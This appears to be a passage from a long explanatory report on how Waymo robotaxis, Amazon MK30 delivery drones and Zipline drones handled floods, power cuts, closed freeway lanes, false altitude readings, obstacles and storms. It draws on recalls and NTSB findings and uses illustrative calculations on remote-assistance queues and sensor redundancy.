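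Five days later, Waymo acted sooner. It paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms, and said that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The pause kept passengers out of the floods and left the streets clear for emergency crews, but it didn't make the cars better at judging floodwater.

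### How Waymo tests its cars in bad weather

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), published six months before the San Antonio flood, describes a four-step approach to weather. Engineers study the range of conditions, design one system to handle them, and test it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Waymo then expands the service, with guidelines on when the cars will operate in local weather.

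The post is about winter and does not mention flooding. According to it, the software can distinguish snow, slush and ice from a normal road surface, and a car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Engineers expose the cars to extreme situations on closed courses, such as losing grip on ice. They also simulate rare events, including a snowfall in New Orleans that Waymo describes as once-in-100-years.

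Slowing down is appropriate on a slippery road, but a car that reaches deep water must decide to stop or turn back. A car could pass many tests of how well it slows down without having to make that decision. The San Antonio car's behaviour would have been reasonable on slush, though the recall documents do not link the defect to Waymo's work on winter driving.

The post also describes each car as a mobile weather station that shares its measurements with the rest of the fleet in its city. In a flood, the first car to reach deep water could warn the others. Several Waymo cars had trouble with floodwater in Atlanta on the same day, according to The Washington Times, so any warnings they shared did not keep all the others out.

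Waymo could already simulate floods before the San Antonio incident. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026), published about ten weeks earlier, describes a system that generates simulated camera and lidar data for scenes that are rare or dangerous in real life. Its examples include a tornado and a suburban cul-de-sac submerged in stagnant floodwater with floating furniture.

Waymo's ability to simulate a flood does not show that it had tested its planner on one like San Antonio's. A street with furniture floating in it is obviously impassable. A harder test would simulate a 40 mph road with water across one dip and repeat the scene at different depths that look the same to the sensors.

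Realistic images would mainly test whether the car detects floodwater, which it did in San Antonio. To test the decision to stop or drive in, the simulation has to be closed-loop and calculate the water's depth and current, and how much grip the tyres keep as the water lifts the car. Without those calculations, a simulated car that drove slowly into a flood would come out on the other side and pass the test. The scoring would also have to penalise needless stops, because otherwise the software could pass by stopping at every puddle.

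## Robotaxis facing a power cut and closed freeway lanes

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, some of them in the way of emergency vehicles. In 2026, Waymo cars made the opposite mistake on freeways, driving into lanes closed for roadworks. In both cases the way traffic was controlled had changed, but the road itself was passable, unlike the flooded road in San Antonio.

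### What the cars were meant to do at a dark signal

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The car then waits until someone answers, according to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services (Waymo, 2026).

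This worked for several hours. Some signals were dark by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post about the power cut, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually recognise a dark signal and cross safely. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The shortage of helpers fits that view, but the cars were also designed to wait for an answer, however long it took.

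### How many cars stopped

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the area that had lost power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, so KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, incorrectly describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

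Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, and a Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company knew of 62 retrievals.

Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. The stops would total 53 hours if they averaged two minutes each, and 266 hours if they averaged ten.

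### When requests arrive faster than answers

An example with invented numbers shows how a shared event overloads remote assistance. Suppose a city has 600 robotaxis and 20 remote assistants, who each need one minute per request, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, so about 10 requests arrive per minute, half of what the assistants can handle. If the cars run into difficulty independently, more than 20 requests arrive in only about one minute out of 600, and the assistants soon catch up.

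A power cut makes all the cars ask more often at the same time. Suppose each now asks once for every 20 minutes of driving. Requests arrive at 30 a minute, so the queue starts to grow by 10 cars a minute. It grows more slowly as it lengthens, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With N cars, T minutes of driving between requests and c answers a minute, the number of stationary cars, W, settles where the remaining cars send requests exactly as fast as the assistants answer them:

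(N − W)/T = c, so W = N − cT

Here W is 600 − 20 × 20, or 200 cars, and each waits W/c, or 10 minutes. The formula applies only when requests would otherwise come in faster than they could be answered.

| Situation | Requests per minute at first | Answers possible per minute | Stationary cars | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 20 | About 10 | 1 minute |
| Power cut affecting 60 cars | 12 | 20 | About 12 | 1 minute |
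| Power cut affecting all 600 | 30 | 20 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| The same, with 25 assistants | 30 | 25 | 100 | 4 minutes |
| The same, with 20 assistants and half the requests | 15 | 20 | About 15 | 1 minute |

Delays stay short until requests exceed what the staff can handle, then grow quickly. This may explain why the trouble in San Francisco began hours after the first signals failed. It also fits Waymo's statement that its confirmation rule, which dates from its early deployment, had worked in smaller power cuts.

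According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo and six other companies answered an inquiry by the US senator Edward Markey, but none disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out whether a company has enough staff for a day when many vehicles need help at once.

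### Why reasonable stops can block a city

The harm done by stopping (C in the flood example) is small for a single car at a dark junction because other drivers can go round it. C rises for every car when hundreds wait at once, because each one blocks a lane, the traffic behind it can back up into the next junction, and drivers run out of ways round. A planner that uses only information about its own car's surroundings will underestimate C.

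The robotaxis also blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on Waymo's flood pauses, wrote for Stanford's internet law centre, CIS, that staff may have to free particular cars before others. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to proceed while another robotaxi is still parked in front of it.

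*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator, describes the effect on emergency services. It identifies 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension did not move cars that were already stuck, as in the city's flood of November 2026.

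A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41. At about 2:20 p.m., before the evening surge, firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.

The city's way of reporting stopped cars also failed. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for the slow hotline as well. Dispatchers who got through still needed Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, the only team that can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

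Waymo counted two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city found at least four incidents in which responders moved a car. SFMTA thinks its records miss many cases because staff were busy with the emergency. It also describes an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

### What Waymo and California changed

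Waymo told the regulator in January 2026 that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as being without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the example above, halving the requests removes the queue without the need to find extra staff at short notice. Human assistants then check fewer crossings, but little is lost if they almost always confirmed what the car had planned.

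At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative could not commit to that. During the power cut, the city had sent two such notices about a fire, and a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew heading to it.

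According to KQED, a 2024 state law requires companies, from 1 July 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026) reported that new rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let local officials electronically close areas to autonomous vehicles during emergencies. These closures can keep more vehicles from entering, but someone still has to move the ones already inside.

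### An officer hidden from view

During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so a self-driving car must be able to obey an officer as well as handle dark signals. One of Waymo's later recalls concerned a failure to obey an officer. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms the outline and says Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

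The car detected the officer and responded correctly at first, but it seems to have treated the instruction as lapsed once the officer was out of sight. A human driver would normally assume it still applied, so the software needs to keep following it until the officer gives a new signal or the car has good evidence that control of the junction has changed.

### Cars that entered closed freeway lanes

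Waymo's freeway mistakes came in clusters. The table combines NHTSA's report on the June recall with later statements from the California DMV and press accounts of the November recall.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Temporary limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Freeway pause, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June |
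| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | A change to operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Recall on 19 November |

The June recall form lists two possible reasons. The software could fail to recognise the roadworks, or it could give too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The form does not identify which reason applied to each car in the Bay Area, although the two need different remedies.

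Invented numbers can again illustrate the second reason. Suppose a planner gives a collision 1,000 penalty points and estimates a 0.5% chance of hitting a merging car if it stays in its lane. Staying then adds 5 points to the score. If driving between two cones adds only 1 point, the planner moves into the closed lane, which appears safe because it is empty. Workers further along may be beyond the range of its sensors, in which case they add nothing to the score. Raising the penalty for crossing a line of cones to 50 points would keep the car out, provided the software recognises the cones as a closure.

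CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that passenger Elliot Slade said his car sped up in a construction zone in May as lanes were merging, despite construction signs and flashing lights. Police chased the car before it left the freeway. His account is consistent with a planner that gave too much weight to the traffic around it, but one ride cannot establish which fault was responsible.

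Waymo's June remedy improved recognition of roadworks, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down helps more in a construction zone than in deep water because it makes a collision less severe. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. In late July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return, so it was probably gradual.

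### California's restriction on freeway driving

The remedy did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 that were carrying out a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The DMV's spokesperson gave both dates in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

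On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on all California freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the new incidents came despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work, including for emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states but continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

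The closed-lane recall of 19 November covers about 4,500 vehicles. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU. tras el ingreso de 11* (2026) reported on 25 November that freeway service was still suspended. Waymo had not finished the software fix when it announced the recall.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, Koopman had already questioned how Waymo validates its quick fixes. The autumn incidents strengthen that criticism, since three of them happened three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures. Waymo's interim flood limits had failed similarly in Atlanta.

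None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury. Waymo's cars were already driving more than four million miles a week in February, but most of those miles do not pass a closed lane, so the total is little help in estimating how often a car gets a closure wrong. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, but three of its cars entered the same closure at Burlingame, which suggests that the errors were not so isolated.

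### Stopping a freight truck on a highway

During the San Francisco power cut, robotaxis requested remote assistance so often that staff could not respond in time. More staff would have helped there, but they would have done little for the cars that failed to recognise freeway closures, because remote assistance can correct a car's decisions only if the car detects that something is unusual.

A freight truck has less time to wait for an answer. If a truck traveling at 65 mph detects an unfamiliar closure 300 m ahead, it can wait at most 5.6 seconds before it begins to stop on a wet road, where it needs 137 m by the stopping distances given earlier. On snow or ice, it needs 244 m and can wait less than 2 seconds. Waiting in the lane, as the robotaxis did, would also leave the truck stationary in front of highway-speed traffic.

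In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Markey that the company's autonomous trucks may ask for advice about an unusual road closure but must remain safe if nobody replies. If nobody does, the truck would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is a better default than waiting in a lane, but the truck needs somewhere to pull off. Roadworks often take up the shoulder, so it may have to leave at an earlier exit.

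A closed highway also affects every truck on the route. If they all pull onto the same stretch of shoulder, they can create a new obstruction, even though each truck has followed its instructions. A dispatcher can prevent some of this by holding trucks at the depot or rerouting them, if the company learns of the closure quickly.

Missing a closure is more dangerous in a truck than in a robotaxi. A loaded 36-tonne truck has about 16 times the kinetic energy of a 2.2-tonne car at the same speed. A rule for handling unanswered requests doesn't help if the truck never recognises the closure. Highway agencies' lists of planned roadworks would provide a second source of information, but crews move cones and close lanes at short notice. The software therefore also has to slow the truck when cones or signs contradict its map, before it has worked out which lane is closed.

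## Amazon delivery drones that shut off their motors in flight

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut off their motors over the company's test range at Pendleton, Oregon, and fell to the ground. The first was at 217 feet (66 m) and the second, four minutes later, at 183 feet (56 m). No one was hurt. The drones had a wrong measurement of their own height, whereas Waymo's cars had responded wrongly to floodwater and closed lanes around them.

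Both drones were MK30s, the model Amazon's Prime Air service uses for deliveries. An MK30 has six motors and weighs 78 lb (35 kg) without a parcel, according to *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The drone takes off vertically, cruises on its wings and drops the parcel from about 13 feet. Except in emergencies, it lands only at its launch pad.

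### From a wrong height to stopped motors

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reprints the most detailed account of the crashes, a Bloomberg report. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its asphalt pad and began its landing sequence. It then cut power to all six propellers. The second drone did the same above a taxiway. One drone caught fire on impact, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon hits pause on drone delivery after crash reports*.

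The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" because of an incorrect altitude reading from newly installed software, as DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reported. The software then stopped the motors. This is the right response on the pad, where spinning propellers can injure staff or tip the drone over, but an incorrect altitude reading was enough to trigger it in the air.

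A drone that shuts off its motors at 66 m has little chance of recovering. Without air resistance, it would fall for 3.7 seconds and hit the ground at 36 m/s (81 mph). The software would have to detect the fall, restart the motors and stop the descent within that time.

The MK30 measured its height with lidar. At 66 m, a laser pulse returns from the ground after about 440 nanoseconds, while a pulse that hits a raindrop half a metre below the drone returns after about 3 nanoseconds. If the software accepts the earliest reflection above a certain strength, it can mistake a cluster of raindrops for the ground. A more sensitive setting helps the lidar detect dark or distant ground but also picks up more reflections from raindrops. According to DroneDJ, the update increased the lidar's sensitivity.

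### Whether it was raining

Bloomberg reported that both drones were flying through light rain. Citing NTSB documents, it attributed the false readings to a software update that made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But according to *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an article in the aviation magazine FLYING, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day.

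The NTSB's stated cause is narrower than Bloomberg's account. TallyAero's *N724PA* (2026) lists two NTSB records for Pendleton on that date. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the probable cause from one of them, WPR25LA063, as "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. This supports the role of the update and the false height, but it mentions neither lidar nor rain. The same record classes the weather as visual conditions, meaning that visibility and cloud allowed pilots to fly by sight. Light rain can fall in such conditions, so the classification does not rule it out.

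Bloomberg and FLYING might both be right if their statements are based on different observations. For a later crash at Pendleton, NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* used a weather reading taken 20 minutes after the accident at a station one nautical mile away. If the December report relied on a similar reading, the station could have missed a light shower over the range. But this possible explanation fits poorly with FLYING's statement that there was no rain all day.

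The update probably doesn't fully explain the failures, since the first drone had taken off, made its delivery and flown back before it failed. The two drones failed within four minutes of each other, which suggests that the same thing triggered both failures. Rain could have been the trigger, but so could dust or a step in the landing sequence.

The disagreement matters when choosing a remedy. A rule against flying in rain would have prevented the crashes only if it was raining, while requiring a second, independent sign that the drone had landed before shutting off the motors would have prevented them either way.

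### The switches that Amazon removed

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, measured its height with lidar but also had two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushed in at touchdown. Such switches are common in the landing gear of other aircraft. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the MK27 registered a landing if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that this backup might have prevented them.

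Under the two-of-three rule, the motors very probably would have kept running in the air. The lidar would have indicated the ground, but both switches would have indicated that nothing was touching them, and their two readings would have overridden the lidar's. The motors would have stopped only if a switch had also failed at that moment.

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors.

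Kudrna has a point, because switches are not the only way to confirm a landing and they can fail too. If mud or ice jammed both prongs, a drone using a two-of-three rule would follow their false readings even if its lidar was working correctly. But in her reply Kudrna did not identify anything on the MK30 that should have kept the motors running in December. Amazon said it had since combined several sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading could not cause an accident, which suggests that such a reading could have caused one before the change.

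Amazon has not explained why it removed the switches. Bloomberg suggested that engineers may have wanted to reduce cost and weight, or that the switches mattered less once Amazon gave up on landing in customers' yards. The second explanation is incomplete because, according to the FAA, the MK27-2 also dropped parcels from the air and normally landed only at its pad. Any drone that returns to a pad still has to detect that it has landed.

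### Requiring independent signs of landing

A cross-check requires two or more signs of landing before the software stops the motors. These might be a lidar height reading near zero and either a pressed switch or an air pressure reading that matches the pressure at the pad.

The second measurement can be imprecise. Air pressure falls by about 12 pascals for every metre of height, so a barometer at 66 m reads nearly 800 pascals less than it does on the pad. The barometer may be off by several metres, which is too much to detect the moment of touchdown but still accurate enough to show that a drone at 66 m has not landed.

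The software can also check each new height against the drone's recent ones. A drone that descends at no more than 5 m/s (an illustrative limit) needs at least 13 seconds to come down from 66 m, so the software can reject a height that drops from 66 m to zero in a tenth of a second.

Software can also check that a drone has landed before shutting off its motors. For example, it could reduce thrust for half a second to 30% below the level needed to hover. A drone on the pad would stay where it is, while one in the air would start to accelerate downwards at about 3 m/s² and drop less than 40 cm. Its motion sensors can detect this in time for the software to restore full thrust.

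All these checks delay the shutdown, but a short delay on the pad does little harm. The stopping rule from the flood example applies here. If p is the probability that the drone is still flying, L the loss if it falls and C the loss from waiting for another measurement, the software should stop the motors only when p is below C/L. If a fall is 10,000 times as bad as a short wait, the probability that the drone is on the ground must be above 99.99%.

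Adding sensors raises that certainty only if they fail for different reasons. Two lidars side by side measure through the same rain, and if one update makes both accept reflections from raindrops, both will report the same false height. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

A simple model shows how much it matters. Let q be the probability that one sensor falsely indicates the ground during a flight, and β the share of those false indications whose cause affects both sensors. The probability that both are wrong is then approximately:

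P = βq + (1 − β)²q²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. The table uses an invented value of 1 in 10,000 for q and a fleet total of 6,000 flights a day. Amazon puts the total at nearly 6,000, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*.

| Landing check | False landings per flight | Average time between false landings |
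|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 days |
| Two sensors, 10% of causes shared | 1 in 100,000 | 17 days |
| Two sensors, 1% of causes shared | 1 in 1 million | 5 months |
| Two sensors, no shared causes | 1 in 100 million | 46 years |

A second sensor loses most of its benefit if even a small share of failures have a cause that affects both sensors. For the MK30, a barometer or a squat switch would complement the lidar better than another optical sensor such as a camera, which fog and dust can also impair.

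Amazon's engineers knew that a component and its backup can fail for the same reason. In a blog post about its testing in early 2025, Amazon gave the example of both drawing on the same power source, a weakness its team designs the drones to avoid. A software update can give two sensors a similar shared weakness if it changes how the drone interprets both.

The post also reported 5,166 test flights. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 flights, that many flights have only about a 40% chance of revealing it, and a new update can introduce a fault that earlier flights could not have revealed. Deliberately creating the fault is more efficient, and Amazon already does this when it disables a drone's main flight computer in the air to check that the backup takes over. A similar test for landing detection would feed the software a height of zero while the drone is at 66 m and check that the motors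 keep running.

### The pause and the repair

Amazon kept flying customer deliveries for a month after the crashes, then paused the service on 17 January 2025 to change the software. It said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. A spokesperson told DroneDJ that tests at the closed site push aircraft past their limits and that Amazon expects such incidents there. That explanation is less convincing for a simulated delivery in, at most, light rain than for a test with a deliberately disabled motor, such as the one in September 2024 in which two MK30s collided after an operator's error.

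Amazon said it made the changes because of dust. Flights around Phoenix had shown that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, cause wrong readings of the drone's height above the ground. The company wrote that it had never had an actual safety issue with the sensor. This may be true of its customer flights, but two of its test drones had already crashed because of wrong height readings.

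The FAA approved the updates, including changes to how the drone senses altitude, on 12 March, and customer deliveries resumed in April. Kudrna declined to describe how the new system works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the added inputs are independent of the lidar or whether rain, dust or a bad update could still affect them all.

### A contingency landing that struck a cart

During the pause, Amazon tested how an MK30 lands when it has to abandon a flight. According to FLYING, unexpected weather, an obstacle, other air traffic or several system failures can trigger this "safe contingent landing". The drone switches to vertical flight and scans for a clear place to land.

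On 21 February 2025, staff at Pendleton placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as intended, but hit the cart on the way down and came to rest beside it. It then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The weather was clear, with a light wind.

The test covered how the drone chooses where to land when staying in the air is unsafe. The MK30 avoided the drone above but not the obstacle below, and the NTSB gave its failure to keep clear of the obstacle as the probable cause. The report does not explain the second take-off. The software may not have registered the landing, which would be the opposite of the December error. A landing check that is too strict can leave the motors running on the ground, so engineers have to test for both errors.

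### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on delivery flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The wind was calm and visibility was 10 miles, so a weather limit would not have prevented the collisions.

Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from a rooftop in the morning and around midday. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a copy of the investigators' factual text, puts that morning's scan at about 6:58. The crane was already on site, but its crew raised it later, between 7:30 and 8:00. It reached about 197 feet, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. The first drone struck it at 9:49. Because the next scan was not due until around midday, the raised crane could have stood there for about four hours before anyone at Amazon noticed it.

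In the first collision, the drone needed to detect and avoid a crane that was missing from its map. Amazon had described raising a crane in a drone's path as part of its testing, yet both drones hit this one. After an internal review, Amazon said that there had been no issue with the drones or their technology, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to HeadTopics' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Michigan garage after dropping off shampoo*. More frequent inspections would shorten the time a crane can go unnoticed, but they do not explain why the drones' own sensors failed to prevent two collisions.

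The second collision also involved a decision to launch. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) shows that the second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56, more than seven minutes after the first drone's flight data had stopped, and hit the crane less than two minutes later. Even without knowing about the crane, Amazon could have prevented this collision with a rule that suspends a route as soon as a drone on it stops sending data. The rule would cause some needless pauses when only the data link had failed, but a drone that has not taken off can wait safely on its pad.

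### Cables above back gardens

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, delivered a parcel and hit an internet cable as it climbed out of the customer's yard. The decision at issue was its route out of the yard. Reuters reported that a propeller became entangled and the motors then shut down, bringing the drone down in a controlled descent. Amazon called this a safe contingent landing. The collision damaged the propellers and the cable but injured nobody. Stopping the motors may well have been right, since the drone was low and could not fly away with a propeller caught in the line.

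Thin cables are hard to detect. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that covers a 90° view, a cable 1 cm thick and 10 m away is only about one pixel wide. Maps often leave out the small lines that run to individual houses, so the drone may have no other warning.

The problem recurred a year later. Mint reported that on 20 November 2026, an MK30 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery, lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. Javed and Schwartz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, reported damage to the garage. According to the FAA's preliminary report, the drone also became entangled in power lines. Amazon tests whether an MK30 can keep flying after software stops one motor, but that test does not reproduce a collision that breaks a propeller and leaves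 the drone tangled in wires.

Jim Brennan, whose household had ordered the parcel, watched the drone rise from beneath the wire. The drone had come down without hitting the wire, so at least one clear path existed. A planner that stored the descent path and retraced it would probably have avoided the strike, unless wind pushed the drone off that path.

Three days after the crash, the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) later reported that both the NTSB and the FAA were investigating. Amazon was also investigating a crash in early 2026, when an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reported that, according to a resident who filmed it, the drone had moved slowly towards the building. That could mean that the drone failed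 to detect the wall or had a wrong estimate of its own position, and only its flight data could show which.

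## Delivery drones in wind and storms

The two Amazon drones that shut off their motors over Oregon fell in light rain at most. Zipline, an American company that began delivering medical supplies by drone in Rwanda in 2016, has to cope with thunderstorms. According to *Autonomous Delivery At Scale Even in Stormy Weather!* (Celenza, 2024), a set of slides by the head of the company's weather team, its drones meet hurricane-force winds every year. Hurricane force begins at about 33 m/s, so a drone that flies at 30 m/s would move backwards over the ground when heading into such a wind.

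### Measuring wind from the drone's own motion

The FAA's *Reevaluation of the 2022 Final Environmental Assessment* (2026) describes the two kinds of drone that Zipline flies. The older P1 is a small fixed-wing plane that drops parcels by parachute. The newer P2 takes off vertically, hovers over the customer's yard and lowers the parcel on a line.

Zipline's drones estimate the wind without a wind vane. In the company's account of its weather system, Eric Watson, a regulation expert at Zipline, explains that a drone measures its position, velocity, orientation and acceleration, and that software uses these to calculate the forces acting on it. For example, if a drone's tilt and thrust imply that it is moving north through the air at 30 m/s, but satellite positioning shows that it is moving over the ground at only 22 m/s, then it is flying into an 8 m/s headwind.

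According to Celenza, the drones measure wind to within about 1.5 m/s and temperature to within about 2.5 °C, along with humidity and air pressure. They take readings 50 times a second, so a drone flying at 30 m/s takes one every 60 cm. The wind readings can easily distinguish a storm from a breeze, but not a 13 m/s wind from a 14 m/s one.

### Predicting severe wind from satellite images

Zipline worries most about the winds from gust fronts. Gust fronts form when rain falling from a thunderstorm drags cold air down, and the air spreads out in all directions when it hits the ground. There are few weather stations along the drones' routes, but satellites can detect the clouds that produce these winds.

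Celenza's team matched satellite images with the winds that drones had recorded in the same places, then trained a model to estimate the wind at flying height from an image alone. The model can therefore map severe wind where no drone is flying. By 2020, the drones had collected more than a billion measurements for this purpose.

The slides show the model's predictions for storms in Ghana on 26 January 2023 and 16 April 2024. An earlier slide dates a storm in Ghana to 16 February 2024, so either there was a third storm or one of the dates is wrong. Celenza says the model can also predict wind direction.

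A slide on how well the model works shows one chart for training data and one for test data. The text gives no error rate, false-alarm rate or indication of how many minutes ahead the model can predict. It also doesn't explain how the team separated the two sets of data. The separation matters because two readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one goes into the training data and the other into the test data, the model can score well by memorizing the storm. A fair test would hold back entire storms. The team may have held back the Ghanaian examples in this way, but the slides don't show whether it did.

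As the model improves, there are fewer new examples of severe wind to train it on, because the drones avoid storms. Zipline could draw on years of flights from before it had the model. It did not have that option in the United States, and Celenza notes that the company cannot fly into thunderstorms as easily there to train a model.

### Moving to the United States

Drones in the United States also face icing, snow, low cloud and poor visibility. The country has better weather data than West Africa, but Celenza found gaps in the data. The government's main short-range model, HRRR, divides the country into squares 3 km wide and does not portray thunderstorms accurately. Neither HRRR nor models with a resolution of 300 m show an eddy behind San Bruno Mountain in California.

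Zipline compared wind speeds from the HRRR weather model with measurements from 101 flights over gentle terrain at Pea Ridge, Arkansas. The comparison tested only the model's estimates of wind in the current hour. A launch decision depends on the wind throughout the flight, which is harder to predict.

Celenza's plan for storms was to avoid areas that a national radar network marks as stormy. Radar detects a storm only once it contains rain or ice, and a new one can form while the drone is in the air. The most cautious version of the plan therefore assumes that every storm on the radar will expand in all directions during the flight. If storms expand at 10 m/s (an illustrative value), a 15-minute flight needs a margin of 9 km, while a 3-minute flight needs less than 2 km.

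Most of Zipline's American flights are short. In April 2026, the company put its average flight time in Texas at 3 minutes (Zipline, 2026). Its long-range drones can cover up to 120 miles on a round trip, according to Sowa's *Manna z nieba. Albo burrito. Nowy trend zyskuje na popularności*, which cites The Verge. The weather has far less time to change unexpectedly during a short suburban delivery than during a long-range flight.

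Zipline's software now makes the launch decision. A 2026 job advert, Zipline's *Head of Weather Intelligence*, describes an automated system that makes "real-time operational go/no-go decisions" and forecasts when deliveries will have to pause. The company's earlier account described a tool that helps people decide. One reason for the change may be the number of drones each pilot can oversee. Slides that Zipline (2026) prepared for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, list US approvals for flight in zero visibility and for up to 100 drones per pilot, and one person could hardly judge the weather separately for 100 flights.

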